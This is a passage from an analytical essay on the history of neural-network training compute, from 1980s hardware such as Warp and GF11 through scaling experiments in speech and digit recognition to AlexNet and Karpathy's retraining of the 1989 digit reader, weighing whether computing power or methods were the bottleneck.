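| Warp, Carnegie Mellon | 20 | 480 |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 40 | 960 |
| Ring Array Processor, Berkeley | about 100 | 2,400 |
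| GF11, IBM | 901 | 22,000 |

Hanson's question about typical and largest machines matters here because in 1989 IBM's experimental GF11 was more than 26,000 times as fast as a Sun-3. But these speeds depend heavily on how each program worked. GF11 gave every processor different examples and changed the weights only after a complete pass through the data, while LeCun's program changed them after every example. Witbrock and Zagha noted that NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, could master its task in ten passes if the weights changed often. On GF11, ten passes would change the weights only ten times, which they doubted would be enough. They estimated that more frequent changes would cut GF11's speed to about 180 million connections per second. The machine was also unfinished, and only 356 of its 566 processors worked reliably enough for them to use.

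Carnegie Mellon's Warp was closer to an everyday tool. In *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988) reported that a ten-processor Warp machine, which cost about $350,000, processed 17 million connections per second. That was 340 times as fast as the computer on which NETtalk had first learned. They used Warp to train a network that found the road in pictures for a self-driving van. The network had 105,084 connections and went through about 50,000 simulated road images 40 times.

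Even before LeCun's paper, a well-equipped group could do much more training than the digit reader received. Training the road network took about 9 × 10^11 FLOP, some 14 times as much as the digit reader, if we count four operations for each connection in the first layer and six for each connection in the other layers. This took three and a half hours on Warp, compared with three days for the digit reader. Labelled pictures were scarce, so the group also had a computer draw them.

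Speech researchers had the clearest need for more speed. Witbrock had worked on a network for recognising spoken digits that needed about 10,000 passes through its training data. A typical run took a week on a Convex C-1. He and Zagha wrote that a simulator "several orders of magnitude faster" might make it possible to try continuous spoken English. The speech group at Berkeley regarded network training as the limit on its research, so it built its own computers. Its Ring Array Processor had up to 40 signal-processing chips. Kahn, Bilmes and colleagues measured up to 574 million connections per second on it when the network was only running, but 106 million when it was learning.

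According to *Vector Microprocessors*, these researchers routinely ran jobs of a "GFLOP-day", a billion operations per second for a whole day. That is 8.6 × 10^13 FLOP, about 1,300 times the training compute of LeCun's digit reader. The Berkeley group then designed a faster chip. *SPERT-II*, by Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues, describes a board that carried this chip and plugged into a workstation. On complete training runs, the board was between 6 and 20 times as fast as a SPARCstation 20, according to the *CNS-1 Progress Report* (1995). The older Ring Array Processor had been about 100 times as fast as a workstation of its own time, so ordinary computers were catching up with the specialized ones. The *CNS-1 Final Report* (1997) describes the group's larger plan, which was to give neural-network researchers dozens of copies of a machine capable of a billion connection updates per second.

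Many other projects needed far less computing power than their machines had. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a survey of the field in 1987 and 1988. Researchers presented 77 applications for the survey, published as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), and the panel chose 11 typical ones for closer review. Existing simulators could easily handle all 11. Only four were in practical use, all on personal computers without special hardware. One of the other seven was a network that told an undersea rock from a metal cylinder by its sonar echo. It had about 744 connections and learned from 104 examples, shown about 30,000 times in total. A Sun-3 workstation could have done this training in eleven minutes.

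The study nevertheless concluded that hardware was "limiting the development of important neural network applications" and warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". Its authors were helping to plan a funding programme, which gave them a reason to stress needs that money could meet. The two findings are compatible if researchers never started ambitious projects because they knew their machines were too slow. But the study also called for research on how to train and scale up large networks, because mathematical theories of training covered only networks of modest size. It also reported that parallel computers were hard to program, so they were less useful to researchers than their rated speeds suggested.

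### Training compute before 2010

Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used for training doubled every 21.3 months in the years before 2010. At that rate, it grew about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, almost exactly Moravec's figure for computers in general. Even a doubling time of 29 months, the slow end of the study's range, gives growth of more than 5,000-fold. One would expect no such growth if AI researchers' machines had stood still for those thirty years.

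Longer runs could reconcile the two records. The trend line passes through about 7 × 10^5 FLOP in 1960 and 8 × 10^10 FLOP in 1990. A computer doing a million useful operations per second would need less than a second for the 1960 figure and about a day for the 1990 one. The earliest learning programs were so small that researchers could greatly increase training compute by waiting longer, without a faster machine. They could not do this indefinitely, and by 1990 the runs already lasted days.

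The trend describes the computation that notable systems used, which can be far below what was possible. Berkeley's GFLOP-day jobs used dozens of times more computation than the trend line shows for the mid-to-late 1990s. The growth rate depends little on where the early period ends. Moving the end from 2009 to 2011 adds seven systems to the original 19 and shortens the doubling time only to 19.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues found that computation grew faster from the start of the deep learning era but did not jump suddenly at that point.

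### From the digit reader to AlexNet

Training AlexNet took seven million times as much compute as training the digit reader, and higher speed accounts for a factor of about four million. The Toronto group used two graphics cards where Bell Labs had used one workstation, so each card was about two million times as fast as the workstation. Moore's law accounts for a factor of about 2,900 of that speedup.

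The change to graphics hardware supplies another part. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, report that GPUs at first made deep learning 5 to 15 times faster, and more than 35 times faster by 2012. Using 35 leaves a factor of about 20 unexplained:

| Source of the increase | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Chip progress, doubling every two years | 2,900 | 3.5 |
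| Graphics chip instead of an ordinary processor | 35 | 1.5 |
| Two cards instead of one processor | 2 | 0.3 |
| Longer run | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Remainder | 20 | 1.3 |
| Total | 7 million | 6.9 |

Moore's law alone falls far short of explaining the increase, but it is the largest contribution. Counted in orders of magnitude, it accounts for half of the increase, and graphics hardware accounts for a bit more than a fifth.

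Higher spending explains little or none of the difference in computing power. AlexNet's two graphics cards sold for about $500 each when new. The Sun-3, an older and slower model than LeCun's workstation, typically cost $10,000. The Toronto group therefore probably paid less for its hardware than Bell Labs did, even though it used two processors instead of one.

Part of the remainder may come from programming. The Berkeley slides list a speed of about a million connection updates per second for a SPARCstation 1, a workstation by the same maker from the year of LeCun's paper. That is 24 times the rate of LeCun's run, close to the unexplained factor of 20. The match is only suggestive, because the Berkeley figure is a round number and LeCun's refined training procedure did extra arithmetic that the count leaves out. The remainder also depends on the figure for GPUs, and falls to about 9 with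 the 72.6-fold speed-up that Dean cites. But if a better program could have run many times faster on the 1989 workstation, the hardware was less of an obstacle than the factor of four million suggests.

Thompson and colleagues give a larger figure for chip progress, an improvement of about 50,000 times "in the decades that followed" the 1960s. They do not name a starting year, but it is probably later than 1965. If the growth ran from 1965 to 2009, hardware would have doubled only every 2.8 years and gained half as much as Moravec found for 1960 to 1990 alone. Thompson and colleagues cite Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*, which charts processor speeds relative to the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of 1978. Processors in the chart reach about 50,000 times its speed only in the late 2010s.

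With that starting point, the figure agrees well with the table. Moravec rated a VAX at 1 MIPS and the widely available computers of the late 1980s at 10 MIPS, so a tenfold gain had already happened by 1989. That leaves a factor of 5,000 for the next three decades, and somewhat less for the years up to 2012. Applying the full 50,000 to the period between the digit reader and AlexNet would overstate the speedup of ordinary processors more than tenfold.

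### Growth since 2012

According to Thompson and colleagues, the compute used for neural networks before GPUs grew roughly as fast as the amount a fixed sum could buy, so the cost of a leading system stayed about the same. After 2012, researchers began to use many more chips. ResNeXt-101, an image-recognition network from 2017, trained on eight GPUs for more than ten days. In 2019, NoisyStudent trained for six days on about 1,000 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks.

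Estimates of how fast compute grew depend on which systems one counts. An early OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found that compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. Sevilla and colleagues, who used many more systems, found a doubling every 5.7 months, or a little over fourfold growth a year. They also identified a group of very large systems, starting with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, that used about a hundred times more compute than the rest. Compute in this group doubled about every 10 months, though that estimate is based on only 16 systems. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI analysis found faster growth because it fitted a single trend to both groups.

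Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. Chips that double in speed every two years improve by a factor of only 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of about 3.5 has to come from using more chips, running them for longer, and getting more useful work out of each. Most of these cost money, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

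## Experiments that made networks larger with known methods

Moravec's chart did not show how much researchers would have gained from more computing power, but several groups measured this directly. They enlarged a network, gave it more data or trained it for longer, and changed the method as little as they could. From 1993 onwards, larger networks did better in nearly all of these experiments, which supports the claim that computing power was the bottleneck in the 1990s and 2000s. But the gains were small when the data did not grow too, and the researchers always changed something besides size. None of them tried the unaltered methods of 1986 at AlexNet's scale, so the experiments don't show whether those methods would have worked there.

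### Digits and speech in the 1990s

A larger network isn't always better, because a network with many weights and few training examples can overfit, meaning that it fits accidental details of those examples and then does badly on new ones. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets* (1989), Morgan and Bourlard used simulated data and speech recordings to study how the number of weights affected a network's performance on new examples.

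By 1993 Bell Labs had to decide whether a larger network was worth the computer time. Training it on the full collection of 60,000 handwritten digits would take three weeks, so the group could not try every candidate. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, worked out how to predict the result from shorter runs on fewer digits. They assumed that two error rates approach the same value from opposite sides as the number of training examples, n, grows:

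error on new digits ≈ a + b / n^α

error on training digits ≈ a − b / n^α

Here a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, b determines how large the gap is, and α determines how fast it closes. Adding the two equations gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b / n^α, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. A few runs that need little computing power are therefore enough to estimate all three numbers.

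The group applied this to LeNet, a digit reader by LeCun and others at Bell Labs, and to a version with more feature maps. A feature map is the grid of outputs that a convolutional network gets by sliding one small set of weights across the image, so each extra map lets the network detect one more kind of pattern. After training on 12,000 digits, it was obvious that the larger network would end up making fewer errors. The formula predicted that with all 60,000 digits it would make less than half as many errors as LeNet. The group then spent the three weeks training it on the full set, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

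The formula also shows why size and data had to grow together. Theory puts α between 1/2 and 1, and the group's measurements agreed. Going from 12,000 to 60,000 digits therefore shrinks the second term by a factor of between 2.2 and 5, but the error cannot fall below *a*. Lowering *a* requires a better network, and here a larger one was enough. Cortes and colleagues found that α was smaller on harder tasks, so those needed even more data. They also warned that the best of several candidates at 10,000 examples may not be the best at 60,000, so small trials could have led researchers to pick the wrong method.

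Jackel and Vapnik co-wrote the paper two years before they made their bet about large networks. Both had therefore already seen a larger network do better on a larger dataset, and Jackel bet only that someone would explain why.

The most systematic experiment of the decade was in speech recognition. In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) trained simple networks to identify speech sounds in American news broadcasts. Each network took in nine successive slices of sound, passed them through a single hidden layer, and gave a probability for each of 54 sounds. A separate program then searched for the most likely words. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000) report in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* that the group trained a network for every combination of four sizes, from 500 to 4,000 hidden units, and four amounts of speech, from 9.25 to 74 hours. The word error rate, roughly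 the share of words the system gets wrong, fell over the whole range as network size and the amount of speech increased together.

For a fixed training time, Ellis and Morgan found the best results at about 25 training patterns per weight, where a pattern is one slice of sound with its neighbours. The grid covered ratios from about 3 to nearly 200, so the optimum lay well inside it. If the number of patterns has to grow in proportion to the number of weights, N, and the number of passes through the data stays the same, then:

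training time ∝ N (work per pattern) × 25N (patterns) ∝ N²

This N² growth in computation is much less discouraging than the N³ that Hinton estimated in 1989. A computer a million times faster could train a network a thousand times larger, compared with only a hundred times larger under Hinton's estimate. But the network would also need a thousand times as much data.

The group then doubled the network again, to 8,000 hidden units, and used all 142 hours of speech in the collection. Ellis (1998), in *Broadcast News*, slides from a project meeting, listed the steps:

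| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Version of the labels | Training time | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 1 | 4 days | 39.4% |
| 2,000 | 37 | 2 | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 2 | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 4 | 21 days | 31.6% |

The labels mark which sound occurs at each moment. A trained network can place the boundaries between sounds more accurately than the labels it learned from, so the group used each generation of networks to relabel the speech for the next. One round of relabelling cut the error by 0.8 percentage points with no change in network size. Ellis and Morgan reported diminishing returns from doubling both the data and the network, yet the final doubling, in the table's last row, brought the largest gain, 3.7 points. That gain is hard to interpret because the largest network also had labels that had been improved twice more, and the slides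 do not separate the effect of the better labels from that of the doubling.

By its own rule, the group had too little data. Its largest network had about 2.5 million weights and 32 million training patterns, or 13 patterns per weight. At a ratio of 25, the same computation would have trained a network with about 1.8 million weights on 45 million patterns, or about 200 hours of speech. The rule is approximate, and the group had found it using a different way of encoding the sound. Still, it suggests that a faster machine without more recordings would have helped less than the earlier doublings did.

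Robinson and colleagues put the final run at about 10^15 weight updates on special-purpose hardware. At four to six operations per update, that is roughly a hundredth of the compute used to train AlexNet fourteen years later. Training at this scale still did not make neural networks the best way to recognise speech. The usual method at the time modelled each sound with a mixture of bell-shaped probability curves. Ellis (1998) reported in *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* that the system that included this network came seventh of nine on both test sets in that year's official evaluation. Its error rates were 21.7% and 20.0%, compared with 13.8% and 13.3% for the French laboratory LIMSI.

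By a rough extrapolation, the group would have needed about four more doublings of network and data to match LIMSI, assuming each cut the error by a tenth as the last two had. That would have taken about 250 times as much computation, which is two or three times what AlexNet used, and more than 2,000 hours of transcribed speech. With diminishing returns, it would have taken more. But part of the gap had nothing to do with the size of the network, because the evaluation compared complete systems and the leading groups had put much of their work into adapting to different speakers.

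Speech recognition did switch to neural networks about a decade later. Researchers first credited the layer-by-layer pretraining that Hinton introduced in 2006, but networks with random starting weights later did equally well on several benchmarks. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) concludes that the new systems were "quite similar" to the old neural approaches, but with more computing power, more training data and better ways of adjusting the weights. Two of these three differences are matters of scale, which fits the claim that computing power was the bottleneck for speech from the late 1990s on, provided that the data had grown too.

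### Graphics cards and plain networks

The Berkeley group had built its own computers to train networks of this size, but ten years later a video game graphics card was faster. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained deep belief networks on an Nvidia GTX 280 and on a desktop computer's two-core processor to compare their speed. Hinton's 2006 method builds these networks one layer at a time from unlabelled data. The 72.6-fold speed-up that Dean cites comes from this experiment.

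That figure is for the largest network in the comparison, which had 45 million parameters. Its time to process a million examples fell from about 35 hours to 29 minutes. A network with roughly 0.6 million parameters ran only 12.9 times faster, because small calculations leave most of the card's 240 processing units idle. Networks in which each unit received input from only one patch of the image ran about 10 times faster. Graphics cards therefore helped most with the large, densely connected networks that researchers had avoided. Raina and colleagues listed published deep belief networks with between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. They could now train one with about 100 million in around a day instead of several weeks.

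They measured only speed, and did not test whether their network of 100 million parameters recognised anything better than a small one. They expected larger networks to be more accurate, and pointed out that in language processing, simple methods trained on far more text had beaten newer and more complex ones.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues tested accuracy in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), and their experiment comes closest to running an old method on a new machine. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers had spent a decade moving to more elaborate methods for this dataset. The group went back to plain networks, in which every unit connects to all units of the next layer, and trained them with ordinary backpropagation on a GTX 280 graphics card.

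| Units in each hidden layer | Million weights | Hours of training | Error on test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network misread 35 digits, narrowly beating the best published result of 39, from a convolutional network with layer-by-layer preparation. The improvement over an earlier plain network was larger. In 2003 Patrice Simard and others at Microsoft had reached an error rate of 0.70% with a single hidden layer of 800 units, using about a nineteenth as many weights as the best network. Enlarging that design halved the error. Depth alone did not help, since the network with nine hidden layers did worse than one with four hidden layers and fewer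 weights.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their graphics card trained networks 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed more than six months to train the largest one. They estimated that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried plain networks on MNIST in the 1990s, so the same training would have taken about ten years then. However, the largest network needed a little over 10^15 weight updates, and the Berkeley group's hardware had done about that many in three weeks in 1998. A few laboratories had enough speed for this experiment twelve years earlier, but nobody there tried it.

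The method was also newer than the group's phrase "ancient algorithm" suggests. At the start of every pass, the program distorted all 60,000 digits by rotating, stretching or shearing them and by randomly bending their strokes to imitate an unsteady hand. The network therefore rarely received the same image twice, which made it possible to train 12 million weights on 60,000 digits without overfitting. Simard and others had introduced the random bending in 2003. It takes a lot of computation, but it is an idea about data, and the larger networks depended on it.

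Many researchers believed that backpropagation could not train several fully connected layers, because the error signal fades on its way back. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether such networks really failed or just needed more training time, and theirs learned well with five hidden layers. They used neither rectified units nor any of the newer rules for setting starting weights, even though Hinton later listed the wrong activation function and badly chosen starting weights among the mistakes he blamed for the failures of the 1980s.

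Details of their set-up explain part of this success. They used an S-shaped function stretched so that its slope reaches 1.14, compared with at most 1/4 for the usual one. They drew the starting weights at random between −0.05 and 0.05. When a unit collects error signals from n units through such weights, many of the signals cancel, and the total is typically 0.029 × √n times the size of a single signal. This factor would be 0.2 for a layer of 50 units, but it is between 0.9 and 1.3 for layers of 1,000 to 2,000 units, so the width of the layers kept the signal at nearly full strength as it crossed each one.

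This partly answers an objection to the bottleneck claim. More computing power could make up for some of the missing ideas, because it made wide layers and long training runs possible. But the stretched function was also a refinement, which the group took from a 1998 paper by LeCun and others. The experiment supports the bottleneck claim for about 2003, when all the ingredients except the fast card were available, but it provides little evidence about 1986.

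### Photographs, where more data mattered more

Photographs are harder to classify than digits, and making the networks larger stopped helping sooner. For *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues wrote a program that trained convolutional networks on graphics cards 10 to 60 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cats and lorries. In some runs they shifted each training picture at random by up to 5% of its width, or one or two pixels.

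| Feature maps per layer | Shifted pictures | Error | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 28.87% | 93 |
| 100 | yes | 20.26% | 111 |
| 200 | yes | 19.90% | 248 |
| 300 | yes | 19.51% | 532 |
| 400 | yes | 19.54% | 875 |

In 2011, a group with a fast machine stretched its training data by shifting the pictures, which cut the error by 8.6 points and made each pass about a fifth longer. Quadrupling the number of feature maps cut the error by only another 0.7 points and made each pass eight times as long. The last step, from 300 maps to 400, gave no improvement. The networks had only 50,000 training pictures, and once they were large enough to learn what those contained, more computation helped little.

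Results on NORB, a set of photographs of toys, support the same conclusion. Shifting the pictures reduced the average error from 7.86% to 4.71%, and adding a fixed filter that brings out contrast reduced it to 2.53%. The group noted that NORB has only five different toys of each kind for training, so networks learned the training set within a few passes and then generalised badly.

Large convolutional networks were winning contests before AlexNet on tasks with enough examples. Schmidhuber's review *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes a competition in 2011, a year before AlexNet, on the narrow task of recognising traffic signs. His group averaged the outputs of several networks trained on graphics cards and got 0.56% of the signs wrong. The human volunteers made twice as many errors, another neural network three times as many, and the best method without neural networks six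 times as many. The group's networks combined convolution and backpropagation, which researchers had known since the 1980s, with max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small region of a feature map and dates from the early 1990s.

In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) asked whether size matters more than the learning algorithm. They compared four methods of learning features from unlabelled image patches and varied the number of features from 100 to 1,600. They then trained a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, to name the objects from the features. One of the four methods was k-means clustering, which is decades old and sorts the patches into k groups, representing each group by its average.

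All the methods generally improved with more features. K-means did best on CIFAR-10, classifying 77.9% of the pictures correctly. With 4,000 features it reached 79.6%, better than any published result, including those of networks with several layers. Accuracy also depended heavily on how densely the program sampled each picture. Moving the patch two pixels at a time instead of one lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points, and moving it four pixels lowered it by at least 5. Many researchers used larger steps because their methods were too slow to examine every position.

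The abstract claims that such simple factors "may be more important" than the learning algorithm. The conclusion of the paper claims less, that they can be as important, and the results support the weaker version. With 1,600 features each, the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Correct on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| K-means, reporting only the nearest group | 68.6% |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | 72.4% |
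| Sparse auto-encoder | 73.4% |
| K-means, reporting closeness to many groups | 77.9% |

The two k-means rows use the same clusters. In one, the program records only which cluster a patch belongs to. In the other, it also records how much closer than average the patch is to each cluster. This small change in a formula raised accuracy by 9.3 points, while going from 1,600 features to 4,000 raised it by 1.7. The clustering methods also depended on whitening, a step that removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels beforehand. Coates and colleagues showed that a very simple algorithm, run at a large enough size, could beat much more sophisticated ones run at a smaller size, but the details of the method still mattered.

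Their approach also needed many labelled pictures. Accuracy dropped to 51.5% on STL-10, which has only 100 labelled pictures of each kind of object. Very wide networks took much more computation too, because doubling the number of features in two neighbouring layers quadruples the connections between them. In *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, Coates and Ng made further growth practical with an algorithm that connects each unit only to a selected group of features. This let them stack several layers and reach 82.0% on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on STL-10.

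### AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, a large convolutional network trained on a correspondingly large dataset. The network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 650,000 units and 60 million parameters. Its last layer had 1,000 outputs, one for each category in the ImageNet contest. The training set had 1.2 million photographs, 24 times as many as CIFAR-10, and the network took in crops of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 for CIFAR-10 images.

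The network did not fit in the 3 gigabytes of memory on a single GTX 580 card, so the group put half of it on each of two cards and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. The group wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to train. They expected better results simply from faster cards and larger datasets.

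The contest counted an answer as wrong if the right category was not among a program's five best guesses. The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used no neural network. The winning entry averaged the outputs of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on a larger collection of ImageNet photographs. A single network trained for five to six days on two gaming cards had an error rate of about 18.2%, which accounts for about 8 of the 11 points in the lead.

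Much of the method was old. LeCun's group had used convolution and backpropagation in 1989, and enlarging the dataset with shifted and mirrored pictures was also familiar. Rectified linear units and dropout were newer. Researchers had begun to adopt rectified linear units only a few years before, and Hinton's group had published dropout earlier in 2012. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in a layer each time the network processes a training example. This reduces overfitting because the remaining units can't depend on particular other units being active. The network used dropout in two of the fully connected layers, where most of the parameters are.

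These ideas also changed how much computing power the network needed. In a trial on CIFAR-10, a network with rectified units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with an S-shaped function. If the same factor applied to AlexNet, the older function would have stretched its training to about a month, and the group might have settled for a smaller network. Dropout, by contrast, roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly. It therefore used extra computing power to improve accuracy, and someone with barely enough computing power to train the network once would have had less reason to use it.

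The AlexNet paper also reports the effects of some individual changes. A version with half as many feature maps in most convolutional layers, small enough for one card, had an error 1.2 points higher. Leaving out a step that makes neighbouring feature maps compete also raised the error by 1.2 points. A small change to the pooling lowered it by 0.3 points. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the error by about 2 points, counting only the network's best guess. These effects are all much smaller than the 8-point lead, and the paper doesn't report how the whole network would have done on ImageNet with S-shaped units or without dropout. The results therefore don't separate the effect of size from that of the two recent ideas. They do show that more computing power would have helped even the winners, since they had cut the network to fit their cards.

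### A thousand machines or three

A few months before AlexNet's victory, Google used ordinary processors to train a network with a billion connections. The training, described in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012), took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The network learned from ten million pictures taken from YouTube videos, and although the pictures were unlabelled, one of its units learned to respond to human faces. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post from the week the paper was presented, credited the gains to "throwing more computation at the problem".

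The paper's own comparison gives less support to that view. On a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the network classified 19.2% of the pictures correctly, against 16.7% for the best earlier method. The same network got only 16.1% when the researchers trained it on labelled pictures alone. A slightly deeper version of AlexNet, trained on graphics cards, later reached 32.6% on this collection. The two groups divided the pictures into training and test sets differently, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is large. Unlike Google's network, AlexNet shared weights across the image and learned from labels throughout, and it had less than a tenth as many parameters.

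In 2013 a Stanford group that included Coates and Ng trained a network about the size of Google's in a couple of days on three machines, each with four graphics cards. With 16 machines, the group could train a network with 11 billion parameters. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* distinguishes scaling up through better algorithms from scaling up through more computing power, which can come from adding machines or using graphics cards.

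Using graphics cards seems to count as a hardware improvement, because it reduces the price and the waiting time but not the number of operations. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore exactly 1. On the largest network that Raina and colleagues timed, one card did the work of about 130 processor cores. Twelve such cards would replace about 1,600 cores, a tenth of the number Google used. The Stanford group's cards were newer and faster, which accounts for part of the remaining factor of ten. A cluster of 1,000 machines also loses time passing results between them.

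But a graphics card is fast only if the programmer knows how to use it. Raina and colleagues gave the example of multiplying two tables of a million numbers each. The job took about 20 milliseconds, but the card spent only 0.5% of that time calculating and the rest moving numbers to and from the computer's main memory. Grouping 25 multiplications between transfers could raise the share of time spent calculating to as much as 25%, a fifty-fold improvement on the same hardware. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the parameters on the card throughout training. For sparse coding, another method of learning features, they had to devise a new algorithm whose steps could run in parallel. It was 5 to 15 times as fast as the old one on an ordinary processor.

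Some of this know-how later became unnecessary because Nvidia improved its products. Until 2007, programmers had to express a neural network as a series of drawing operations to run it on a graphics card. Researchers did this from 2005 on, with modest speed-ups, until Nvidia's platform for general programming removed the need. By 2011, Cireşan's group had found that a newer card ran their program two to three times as fast, and that a built-in cache, a small fast memory, did work that programmers had previously done by hand.

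Extra compute can come from better chips or better programs. As long as the learning methods stayed the same, its source doesn't affect the claim that computing power was the bottleneck, but it matters a great deal to the idea that Moore's law set the pace. The Stanford group replaced 1,000 machines with three within a year, a far larger reduction than Moore's law brings in that time.

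## Experiments that applied later methods to old problems

Some experiments train an early network on its original small task with later methods. The best example uses LeCun's 1989 digit reader, which makes about 60% fewer errors with methods from the 2010s. Most of that gain also required longer training, which would have taken only about ten days on the original workstation. For deeper networks, the missing knowledge was mostly how to keep the error signal from fading, and some of the remedies were already decades old when researchers adopted them.

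### The 1989 digit reader, retrained

In *Deep Neural Nets*, Andrej Karpathy (2022) rebuilt the 9,760-parameter digit reader and, like LeCun's group, trained it for 23 passes through 7,291 images. The original run took three days, while his took about 90 seconds on a laptop's ordinary processor, roughly 3,000 times as fast. A graphics card made for data centres was slower than the laptop, probably because such a small network, trained on one image at a time, left most of the card idle.

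The copy is not exact. Karpathy believes that the original images are lost, so he shrank digits from the MNIST collection to 16 by 16 pixels. He also had to guess some details of the design, and he used plain gradient descent instead of the group's refined training procedure. His version misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with about 100 for the original. He then made a series of changes, keeping each one as he added the next:

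| Change | Passes | Test digits misread | Days on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 | 3.0 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 87 | 3.0 |
| AdamW optimiser | 23 | 72 | 3.0 |
| Shifted images | 60 | 43 | 7.8 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 | 10.4 |

The last column assumes that each pass would have taken a little over three hours, as it did in 1989. Karpathy estimates almost 12 days for the longest run because he rounds the increase in training up to a factor of four.

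The loss function is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. LeCun's group used the squared difference between each output and its target. Cross-entropy instead turns the outputs into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right digit. This helps most when an output is far from its target. If a unit with the usual S-shaped function outputs 0.01 when the right answer is 1, the error signal with squared error is the gap of 0.99 multiplied by the slope at that point, 0.0099, which is only about 0.01. With cross-entropy the slope cancels, and the signal is the full 0.99. In Karpathy's run the change cut the errors on the training digits from 45 to zero, but the test errors rose slightly because the network had overfitted.

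AdamW sets a separate step size for each weight, using running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient. It also pulls the weights slightly towards zero, which counters overfitting. The first two changes together removed 10 errors, but with counts of this size, that could be mostly luck.

The largest gain came from randomly shifting the training images by up to one pixel. This works like having more images, so Karpathy trained for 60 passes through the data. He then added dropout, which switched off a random quarter of the values entering the layer with the most parameters, and replaced the S-shaped functions with rectified units. He credits most of the resulting gain to dropout, since rectified units alone had made no substantial difference to the original network.

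The gain therefore came from longer training as well as new ideas. With the original three days of training, the new methods removed 10 errors. They removed the other 40 only in runs that were 2.6 to 3.5 times as long. Karpathy did not report a 23-pass run with shifted images, so some of those 40 errors might have disappeared without the extra time. More passes with the old methods did not help much, so the extra time was useful mainly in combination with the new ones.

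For this network and this set of digits, the limit was know-how rather than computing power. A ten-day training run was practical in 1989. AdamW might have stretched it to two weeks, because it does roughly a dozen operations for each weight after every image, which adds about 30% to the arithmetic. Even that would have been shorter than a single training run at Bell Labs four years later, which took three weeks.

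A second network from the same laboratory supports this. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network with 98,442 connections but only 2,578 parameters. Training it for 30 passes over 9,840 handwritten and printed digits took about three days on a SPARCstation 1. That is about 112,000 connections per second, a ninth of the speed the Berkeley speech group listed for the same workstation model. At the listed speed, Karpathy's longest run would have taken less than 11 hours, not counting AdamW's extra computation.

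The new design misread about 92 of the 2,007 handwritten test digits, so a better architecture and 2.7 times as much computation improved little on the first network. But Karpathy's 32 errors may be too optimistic a target for real mail. Le Cun and colleagues attributed about half of their network's substitution errors, in which it gave a wrong digit, to digits that an earlier program had cut out badly. Another quarter came from wrong labels, which no training method could have corrected.

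They also reported that training time grew much more slowly than results on small artificial problems had suggested. They thought 30 passes were enough because real data contained so much repetition. Hinton published his pessimistic cubic rule in the same year.

Karpathy also trained the network on a larger set of 50,000 images. With the old methods and 100 passes, it misread 54 digits, and the run would have taken the 1989 workstation 89 days. Adding the new methods cut the errors to 24. The new methods made fewer errors with 7,291 images than the old ones did with 50,000, and used less than an eighth of the computation, although the larger set may not have needed 100 passes.

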